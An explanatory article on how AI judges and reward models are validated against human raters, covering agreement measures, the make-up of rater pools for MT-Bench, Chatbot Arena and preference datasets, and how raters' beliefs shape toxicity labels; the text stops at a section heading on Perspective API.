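# Whose preferences AI judges match: how raters' demographics and beliefs shape the human labels that judges are checked against

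## How AI judges are checked against people

An AI judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares texts in place of human raters. Chatbot developers use judges to decide which version of a model gives better answers, and researchers use them to label collections of text too large for people to read. Judges are fast and cheap, and people usually trust them because their verdicts agree with those of human raters. How well that agreement justifies trust depends on which raters were chosen. Raters disagree about what is offensive, unsafe or helpful, partly along lines of race, age, politics, belief and country, so a judge that matches one set of raters may match another less well. Researchers dispute how far judges match some demographic groups better than others, and every answer relies on some measure of agreement.

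### Judges, reward models and reference labels

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up an AI judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a solution to check the answer against. All three need only written instructions, so a developer can change the criteria by rewriting them. The judges tested often favored whichever answer came first, so the team ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

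A reward model also judges responses, but it is trained specifically to predict raters' preferences. Developers collect pairs of responses, ask raters which response in each pair they prefer, and train the model to score the preferred response higher. In the standard formulation, if two responses score r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers use these scores to compare finished models or to train chatbots. A reward model learns its standard directly from a specific set of raters. A general-purpose judge is less directly tied to raters, though Zheng and colleagues suggest that chat models match human preferences partly because they were trained on human feedback. Usually nobody outside the company knows who gave that feedback.

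To validate a judge, researchers have a group of people, the rater pool, label a sample of texts. Their labels are the reference labels. The judge labels the same sample, and the researchers report how often, or how closely, its labels match the reference labels. Most studies also report how well the human raters agree with each other, since it would be odd to expect a judge to agree with the raters more than they agree among themselves.

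*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical recent case. Five experts labelled 135 submissions to a benchmark on scientific discovery, and the study compared three AI judges with the experts' combined labels. On whether a submission was valid, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa (explained below), where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The study used this result to justify scoring the whole benchmark with the AI judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) turned the same idea into a formal test. It adds the judge to a panel of three human raters, computes the agreement of every pair, and reports how many standard deviations the judge is from the human average. A judge close to zero is treated as equivalent to another human rater. The test does not measure whether three other people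 would have labelled the answers the same way.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters, or a rater and a judge, give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance inflates it, because two raters who label at random will still agree on some items. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%. One of them used "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of utterances and on "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, a total of 54%.

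Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

which here comes to (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. The two people achieved about a third of the agreement that was available beyond chance. The correction bites hardest when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of utterances are statements, two people labelling at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time, and an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

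Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters, missing data and ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two labels drawn at random from the twenty differ with probability 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance. On ordered scales, alpha can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In a longer example from the same paper, four observers' ratings give an alpha of 0.74 when the five values are treated as unordered categories and 0.85 when they are treated as evenly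 spaced points on a scale.

Raw agreement is often much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for which people had voted on pairs of answers, and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance, the explanation they give, can account for only part of this gap. With three possible verdicts and a chance level near one third, 85% agreement would still mean a kappa of almost 0.8. Their percentages leave out the comparisons that people had called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Agreement figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each one treated ties.

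Chance correction does not account for who the raters were. Artstein and Poesio note that good agreement cannot guarantee valid labels, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. An AI judge may likewise agree with its reference labels because both reflect the same prejudice.

### A narrow pool

Suppose that 80% of the raters in a pool belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that each rater labels the same number of texts. The judge agrees with raters from A 90% of the time and with raters from B 50% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) The study will report

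0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

Weighting the two groups equally would change the figure to 70%, even though the judge and the labels would stay the same.

Kappa does not help much here. If the task is a yes-or-no label and everyone uses the two answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%. The judge's kappa is then 0.8 with group A and zero with group B, but the pooled kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" by a widely used rule of thumb. A second judge that agrees with both groups 80% of the time would have lower pooled agreement than the first, 80% compared with 82%. A developer who chose by that figure would pick the first judge, even though it agrees with group B only at the chance rate. Merging votes can make the problem worse. If five raters label each text, four from A and one from B, and the study keeps only the majority label, B's rater can never change the result when A's raters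 all agree.

The right weights depend on what the judge is for. Equal weights suit a developer who wants no group to fare badly. Weighting by census shares, which statisticians call post-stratification, suits a claim about a country's population. Both methods require a record of which group each rater belonged to, and few studies report it. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 labelling tasks in papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. Most papers said how they had recruited their raters. But for tasks from 2022 to 2025, papers reported the raters' ages in only 7.3% of cases, their gender in 8.3% and their political orientation in 0.7%. Papers that used human judgments to evaluate a model's output documented their raters less fully than papers that built datasets, although evaluation is where AI judges most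 often replace people. Researchers may have collected some of the missing information without reporting it. The audit also selected papers by keywords such as "human evaluation", which may favour researchers who take the subject seriously, so reporting across the field may be worse.

The audit itself follows the practice it describes. Its team used a language model to extract details from the papers and justified this by showing that the model agreed with a set of settled human labels on 79.9% of entries (alpha 0.61), while pairs of human annotators agreed with each other on 79.2% (alpha 0.59).

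### Comparing whole distributions

Percent agreement, kappa and alpha compare one label with another. When people can legitimately disagree on a question, some researchers prefer to compare the spread of a group's answers with the spread of the judge's. The group label distribution is the share of a group's raters who chose each label for a text. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) measure the distance between this distribution and the probabilities that a judge assigns to the five points of a rating scale.

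Their yardstick is the Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of scale points it travels. To compute it, one takes running totals of both distributions from the bottom of the scale upwards and adds up the absolute differences at every point but the last. On a scale with K points the distance cannot exceed K − 1, which it reaches when the two distributions sit at opposite ends. The similarity score is

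s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 the greatest possible difference.

Occhipinti and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a Reddit comment whose writer hopes certain laws will fall and complains about religious men telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5.

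| Point on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Running total, men | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total, women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the five points mapped to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups have a mean rating of 0.375, so a study that averaged the labels would find no difference between the groups. The Earth Mover's Distance is 0.50 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so s = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

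The judge in this example, a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave the five possible ratings probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.01. Its mean rating is about 0.62, equally far from the men's and women's averages, but its similarity score is 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women. This example covers only one comment and eight raters, so it proves nothing about men and women in general. Across the whole dataset, Occhipinti and colleagues found that the two sexes' average ratings of offensiveness were practically the same.

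The score also has no correction for chance. A judge that ignored the comment and gave each of the five points a probability of 20% would score 0.78 with the men and 0.85 with the women, higher than Llama with both groups, because evenly spread predictions score well when ratings are scattered. Occhipinti and colleagues know of the problem and repeat their comparisons with a cruder measure, whether the judge's most probable answer is also the group's most common one. A value of 0.8 therefore means little by itself, and s is most useful for comparing groups or judges under the same conditions.

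Occhipinti and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of a low score. The judge may misread the text, which makes it inaccurate for every group, or it may miss how one group differs from the others. A better model can fix the first problem without fixing the second.

### Why raters differ, and when it matters

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them misreads a sentence, gets tired or presses the wrong key. These errors have no particular direction, so they tend to cancel out as more people rate the same text. Unclear material also causes disagreement. The annotators in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit agreed well on facts that papers stated outright and much less on matters they had to infer from vague descriptions, and there is no reason to attribute that difference to their age or politics.

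Other differences, which persist however many raters a study hires, come from social identity (race, gender, age, education), beliefs (e.g. political views or attitudes to free speech), and country or culture. In the data that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black raters' average rating of offensiveness was 0.052 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' social and political attitudes changed what they labelled as sexist or misogynist. These influences overlap, since beliefs vary with age and country, and researchers who record only race may mistake an effect of politics for an effect of race. A group average is also a poor guide to how one member will rate. The four women above gave three different ratings, from one end of the scale to the other, and Occhipinti and colleagues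 cite research in which a rater's own past labels or stated values predicted new labels better than demographics did.

The raters' task also matters. When raters apply a label such as "toxic" or "unsafe" to a text, written guidelines can reduce disagreement, though not always by much. In a 2023 study by Haber and colleagues, which the audit cites as an example of good reporting, trained raters were told to apply the guidelines rather than their own beliefs, yet the three raters of each comment all agreed on whether it contained an attack in only 49.4% of cases. An opinion question, such as whether taxes should rise, has no correct label, so the natural reference is the distribution of answers in a population. When raters choose between two responses, they may prefer one because it is correct, because it is shorter or because they like its politics, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that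 their single verdict combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. Evidence that a judge matches a group on one of these tasks is therefore only weak evidence that it matches the group on the others.

For some tasks, the make-up of the rater pool matters little. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, or a program either passes its tests or does not, competent raters of any age or party should reach the same verdict. The AI judge can still make reasoning errors, but a more diverse pool of raters would not change how many it makes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers, the failures dropped to 3.

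Newer judges do much better on such material. On JudgeBench, a test set whose labels record objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against 0.49 for the same model on the preference votes of MT-Bench. Weaker judges showed the opposite pattern. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0.28 on correctness and 0.47 on preferences. Many real tasks involve both correctness and preference. A pharmacist can check the dose in a chatbot's medical advice against a reference book, but pharmacists and patients from different backgrounds may well disagree about whether the advice is too blunt, or too risky to give at all.

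## The raters behind MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and preference datasets

Papers that rely on AI judges often cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Those people were 58 paid labellers, most of them graduate students, and roughly two thousand anonymous visitors to the Chatbot Arena website.

### The MT-Bench labellers

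MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly across eight categories such as roleplay, writing, coding and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and asked labellers from more than ten universities to compare the answers in pairs. The labellers earned $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, and cast about 3,000 votes in total. Zheng and colleagues call them experts, reasoning that graduate students are more skilled than the average crowdworker, but do not report their ages, genders, nationalities or fields of study.

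The labellers worked from almost the same instructions as GPT-4. Both were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let an answer's length affect their verdict. The labellers were also asked to use the tie button sparingly. Sharing the criteria probably raised agreement between the labellers and GPT-4, since people without these instructions might have weighed other things.

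| Who is compared | Ties included (chance 33%) | Ties excluded (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an MT-Bench labeller | 66% | 85% |
| Two MT-Bench labellers | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a Chatbot Arena voter | 64% | 87% |

(The MT-Bench rows cover the opening questions. The figures for the follow-ups are similar.)

The well-known 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human labellers excludes ties, which included cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Removing ties cut the number of votes on opening questions from 1,343 to 859. With all the votes included, GPT-4 matched the labellers 66% of the time, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

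GPT-4's apparent lead over the humans, 85% to 81%, comes partly from how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is a third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always voted with the majority would therefore score above the human average, even if its judgments were no better than the people's. Zheng and colleagues explain this and report, as a ceiling for comparison, that an individual labeller agreed with the majority of labellers 90% of the time when ties were excluded.

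The paper contains a hint that the choice of raters mattered. Its authors also voted, and GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time on the opening questions, compared with 85% for the labellers. This rests on only 201 votes, the authors may have judged a different mix of questions, and the gap shrank to 88% against 85% on the follow-ups. Still, the authors had written both the questions and the judge's prompt, so it would not be surprising if the judge matched their preferences slightly better than other people's.

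Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one of them usually won. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in following instructions, and almost any rater could tell those two apart. A rater's background can matter most in close comparisons, so an average that includes many lopsided ones will tend to hide its effect.

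When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the preferences behind the reference labels were evidently weak, or at least could be changed by a fluent argument.

### Chatbot Arena's voters

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a free website where visitors typed a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site revealed the models' names only after the vote. Voters were unpaid and did not have to register.

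Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 3,000 of the 30,000 votes Chatbot Arena collected in its first month, drawn from 2,114 IP addresses. GPT-4 agreed with these voters about as well as it did with the graduate students, which is mild evidence that the two pools had similar tastes. But the pools also judged different questions and models, and both probably leaned towards people who find chatbots interesting. The Arena figure also has no human baseline, because each voter judged their own conversation and nobody else voted on it.

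The same paper contains an early example of a judge trained and tested on votes from one pool of people. The team trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 Arena votes. It reached 85.5% agreement on the 3,000 test votes with ties excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%, at much lower cost. Because the training and test votes came from the same website, this result shows that a small model can learn what Arena voters like, but it isn't evidence about anyone else's preferences.

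Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. The site had no record of who its users were, but Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that this could bias the results.

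Chiang and colleagues put more effort into showing that the prompts were varied, sorting them into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions. The largest topic made up only about 1% of the prompts. This variety is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the raters were varied too, because a fairly uniform group of people can ask very varied questions.

They also checked the quality of the votes by asking Berkeley graduate students to rejudge a sample of the conversations. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, looking up facts. In a sample of 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, the original voters agreed with the two students 73% and 78% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 90% of the time. In a second sample, of GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the voters agreed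 with the students 74% and 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% of the time.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and students to voters who overlooked factual errors. The win rates fit this explanation. The voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 in 81% of the contests, and the students preferred it in 89% and 87%. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred it in 79%, closer to the voters than to the students who had checked the facts. The disagreements between the students are harder to attribute to carelessness. Chiang and colleagues say that many of these prompts had no single right answer and that either response could be defended. The check therefore suggests that the voters were competent, but it compares one unrepresentative group with an even smaller one.

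To catch people on the platform who vote at random or try to manipulate the rankings, Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models and flagging users whose votes differ too much. Sincere voters with rare tastes could also be flagged, because their votes would differ from past votes too and the test can't distinguish them from the people it is meant to catch. In a trial on 25 users who had typed nonsense or endless repetitions and 25 ordinary users, the stricter setting flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. Nothing in the trial suggests that sincere voters were flagged often.

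### Voters who became harder to please

A site's pool of raters can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only contests between fixed versions of models, such as dated releases and models with published weights. Any shift over time in the verdicts on the same two models must therefore come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

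For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Which model people preferred changed much less. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share slipped during 2023, when votes were few, and showed no trend in 2024.

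Chen and colleagues found that the rise persisted after they controlled for the language, difficulty and type of prompt. It also appeared among easy English prompts, and changes to the website did not account for it. New voters with higher standards contributed to the rise, since people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Individual voters also became harsher over time. Among about 24,500 voters whom the team could follow for a month or more, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. The team favours the explanation that people judge a chatbot against the best they have come to expect from chatbots in general, and chatbots kept improving.

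The data cannot show whether voters raised their standards or got better at spotting flaws. The public log also contains no text, so the controls for prompts rely on labels that a language model assigned.

Arena votes that express a preference between two answers are safer to check a judge against than labels such as "acceptable" or "bad", because the preferences changed less over time. The same label reflected a more lenient standard in 2023 than a year later, so a judge tuned to the older labels would look too generous beside the newer ones. The risk for agreement figures that include ties is somewhere in between, at least where researchers count "both are bad" as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did when they trained Vicuna.

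According to the study, the log held about 1.8 million votes from some 492,000 voter identifiers by mid-August 2024. The identifiers are scrambled network addresses, so one person may have several and an office may share one. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed. Only 57% of those votes were on English prompts, whereas 77% of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues had counted in January were in English. The two papers looked at different selections of the data and may have identified languages differently, but a fall of that size suggests that the voters of mid-2024 were more international than those of the first year. The log has no field for age, gender, education or country.

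### Contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers

The datasets that developers use to train chatbots and reward models have their own raters. Chiang and colleagues compare their dataset with the "helpful and harmless" data that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers in 2022 and with OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that published its conversations in 2023. The averages in the fourth column are calculated from Chiang and colleagues' counts.

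| Dataset | Conversations | People | Conversations per person | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 338,704 | 143 | about 2,370 | 1 |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | 13,500 | about 5 | 35 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | about 3 | 149 |

Anthropic's dataset is the largest of the three but came from by far the fewest people. A reward model trained on it learns the preferences of 143 crowdworkers in great detail, and if a few of them supplied most of the labels, as often happens, the effective number is even smaller. The comparison does not include the raters' age, gender or nationality.

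OpenAI did publish some of these details for InstructGPT, the model that established the method of training chatbots on human preferences. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and there were roughly equal numbers of men and women. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly because their labels agreed with those of its own researchers. This screening removes careless workers, but it may also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

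OpenAssistant had more than 300 times as many contributors, but they were a much less balanced group. About 89% of those who answered its survey were men, and the median age was 26. The number of raters is therefore a poor guide to their variety. Forty contractors hired in several countries can differ more from one another than thousands of volunteers who heard about a project through the same online communities.

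AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project from Stanford, used language models to simulate human preferences so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. It checked the simulation against preferences from 16 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The simulated raters were AI judges, and they imitated the preferences of those 16 people.

None of these projects aimed for a representative sample of raters. Later projects recorded more about who their raters were. HUMAINE recruits raters by age, ethnicity and political party, and PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

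### Small panels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who validate an AI judge today often use far fewer raters than Zheng and colleagues did. Whether that is a problem depends on what they ask the raters to do.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) checked its AI judge against one person's labels. Its benchmark presents a model with two equally qualified candidates, for a job or a flat, say, who differ in race, gender, class or age, and asks either who is likely to be chosen or who should be. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labels each response as favouring the first candidate, the second or neither. The human annotator, who could not see the judge's labels, coded 720 responses and agreed with the judge on 98.8% of them (kappa 0.978).

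A larger panel would probably have changed little, even though the topic is about as politically charged as any in this field. The judge is instructed to identify which candidate gets the better outcome and to ignore tone and disclaimers, so labelling is close to reading comprehension. A second model from another company agreed with the judge almost as closely, at a kappa of 0.985. The contested question is whether equal treatment is the right answer, which Bhargava and colleagues settled when they designed the benchmark. They acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate. If they had asked the annotator whether each response was fair, one person's view would not have been enough.

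*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models really give worse answers when a question is reworded, or whether rigid scoring rules only make it look that way. Three undergraduates from the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared 3,600 answers with a reference answer and marked each as correct or not, with instructions to count ambiguous answers as wrong. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with the students' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.92.

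For most of this material, other students would have given the same verdicts. The judge and the majority of students agreed perfectly on one set of multiple-choice science questions. Agreement was lowest, at 0.67, on questions about the plots of novels and films, where raters have to decide whether a loose paraphrase means the same as the reference. The students agreed with each other only slightly more on these questions (0.69, on a version of kappa for several raters). Familiarity with a story's language or setting might affect such decisions, but the differences could equally be ordinary mistakes. Hua and colleagues report that all three students were Asian or Asian American and fluent in English, which is more than most papers disclose.

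Hua and colleagues put this result under the heading "LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation Aligns with Human Annotations". That is true for matching answers against a key, but a developer who cited the 0.92 to support a judge that scores helpfulness or offensiveness would be relying on evidence from a much easier task.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses from 0 to 100 for overall quality, a judgment on which tastes can differ. The responses answered questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, following instructions and writing. Two small open judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored the same responses three times each. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Both judges scored the responses higher than the humans did, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen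 by nearly 10. Their scores were also very consistent, with Llama giving exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses.

Any two of the nine annotators, by contrast, correlated at 0.967 on average, and no pair fell below 0.939, which is remarkably high for open-ended scoring. They may have agreed because the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a model so weak by current standards that many of its answers were probably bad in ways nobody would dispute. The annotators may also have been very similar people. Tiwari explains what they could see while scoring, but the description of the human evaluation does not say who they were or how they were recruited. The judges' failure is clear either way, because the annotators agreed so closely that the reference labels are unlikely to be at fault. But the results don't show how nine people from another background would have scored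 good essays.

### What papers say about their raters

The lack of detail about these annotators is typical. An audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that few papers report raters' age, gender or politics. Papers gave some account of where the raters came from for 90.4% of labelling tasks, of their expertise for 86.5% and of the number of items they labelled for 86.0%. They mentioned the raters' command of the language (24.0%) and any training for the task (18.7%) much less often, and only 34.1% released guidelines that would let someone else repeat the work.

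The 90.4% figure reflects a lenient standard. A paper met it by saying that the raters were crowdworkers, the authors or some other named group, so "we asked students" was enough. The figure is also one of the audit's less reliable ones, because the language model that read the papers chose the same recruitment category as the human-settled label in only 59% of test cases, though many of its errors may have confused one type of recruitment with another. The model was correct about 97% of the time on whether a paper reported age or gender, so those figures, the bleakest in the audit, are among its most reliable.

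Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked separately at papers on hate speech, bias, stance, humour and similar subjects, where raters' identities matter most. Reporting in these papers was not consistently better overall, though they mentioned recruitment and language background slightly more often than other papers and relied less on their own authors as annotators.

In 2022 the main computational linguistics conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors to reflect on their data, their annotators and the ethics of the work, but it has had no obvious effect on reporting. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and improved more slowly after 2022. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. Kunilovskaya and colleagues considered whether the slowdown came from the growing number of papers that use people to evaluate model output, which tend to report less, but this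 cannot be the whole explanation because reporting levelled off at about the same time in papers that build datasets.

They recommend that papers on subjective topics state their raters' age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation where relevant, with care for privacy and consent. This takes little space for a small panel. They describe the 12 people who labelled the audit's test papers in one paragraph, listing two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. Five were women and seven were men, and they were from Italy, Germany, India, China and Russia.

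## Raters' beliefs and what they label as toxic

A description like this leaves out raters' beliefs, which can matter more than race or gender for labels such as "toxic" or "racist". In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to rate social media posts and answer questions about their attitudes, then looked for links between the two.

### Two studies with different samples

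In the first study, 641 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five were vulgar. The anti-Black posts contained no swearing; one was a question about why there is no white history month. Three research assistants all agreed that the posts in African American English were neither vulgar nor offensive to minorities. The vulgar posts contained swearing about harmless things, such as mosquito bites.

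Of the raters, 85% were white and 13% Black; 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Mechanical Turk workers tend to be white and liberal, so Sap and colleagues screened people by race and politics before inviting them. Some of their advertisements emphasised free speech and others hate speech, which may have attracted people with strong views on either. Raters scored how offensive each post was to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. The team averaged the first two scores into one measure of offensiveness.

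The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling job: 173 raters gave 3,171 ratings to 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters scored each post. The posts came from existing datasets and could combine features, such as swearing in African American English. To save time, the team used one question per attitude instead of the full scales.

### What attitudes predicted

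The table shows how raters' attitudes correlated with their average ratings of each kind of post in the first study. A negative figure means raters who scored higher on the attitude gave lower ratings. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Attitude | Sample item | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Vulgar posts, rated offensive |
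|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights" | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Harm of hate speech | "Offensive language is harmful to minorities" | 0.53 | – | – |
| Freedom of offensive speech | "People should be allowed to say things that others may consider offensive" | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | "Equality, equal opportunity for all" (how important?) | 0.44 | – | – |
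| Empathy | "When someone is feeling 'down' I can usually understand how they feel" | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | "Traditions and customs" (how important?) | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | "There exists such a thing as good proper English" | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | (self-described) | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Sap and colleagues measured raters' racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire. Raters who scored high saw much less racism in the anti-Black posts, as did conservatives. Both groups saw slightly more racism in the posts in African American English, but a correlation of 0.09 for these posts accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with 33% for a correlation of −0.57 for the anti-Black posts.

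The second study supports only part of this pattern. Raters with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower racism and offensiveness scores, but the difference between conservatives and liberals on these posts was no longer significant. Conservatives gave posts in African American English clearly higher scores on both measures. For these posts, racist beliefs had a borderline link with offensiveness scores and no link with racism scores. Conservatives also gave much higher racism scores to posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The best-supported finding is therefore that raters with racist beliefs give anti-Black posts lower scores. The evidence that conservatives judge African American English more harshly comes mostly from the second study. In a 2026 study of election content, conservatives applied more hate-speech labels, so these findings don't show that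 conservatives use such labels less in general.

Race itself mattered little. In the first study, Black raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters rated them 3.59. The two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to find African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. The direction of the racial gap can also differ between datasets. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group found content aimed at Black people more toxic than Black raters did, perhaps because they were more wary of causing offence.

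### Separating identity from belief

Sap and colleagues distinguish who a rater is (race, gender and politics) from why the rater might find a post toxic (the seven attitudes). The distinction works well for race and gender, which correlated only weakly with racist beliefs (−0.19 for Black raters and −0.13 for women). Politics is harder to separate from attitudes because conservatism correlated with racist beliefs at 0.70 and with traditionalism at 0.53, so an apparent effect of politics could be an effect of one of these beliefs.

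The main analyses test one characteristic at a time and so cannot settle this, but the published correlations allow a rough check. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two things are related among people who are alike on a third. With x for politics, y for racism ratings of anti-Black posts and z for racist beliefs,

r(xy given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

which gives (−0.441 + 0.703 × 0.574) / 0.582, or about −0.06. Among raters with similar racist beliefs, in other words, conservatives and liberals would have rated the anti-Black posts almost alike. Swapping politics and racist beliefs in the formula gives −0.41, so the beliefs would still matter among people with the same politics. The calculation assumes straight-line relationships and the same raters behind each correlation. It suggests that a researcher who recorded only party would be using a rough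 proxy for the beliefs that matter for these posts.

These findings don't show that the beliefs caused the ratings. Something unmeasured, such as upbringing or the news a person reads, could shape both. In the first study, the raters answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the posts may have influenced their answers. The racism questionnaire and the anti-Black posts also contain similar opinions. A person who agrees that minorities demand too much may already share the opinion in a post complaining about white history month, and few people call their own opinions racist. The correlation of −0.57 may therefore not hold for other kinds of toxic content.

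### The case of Perspective API

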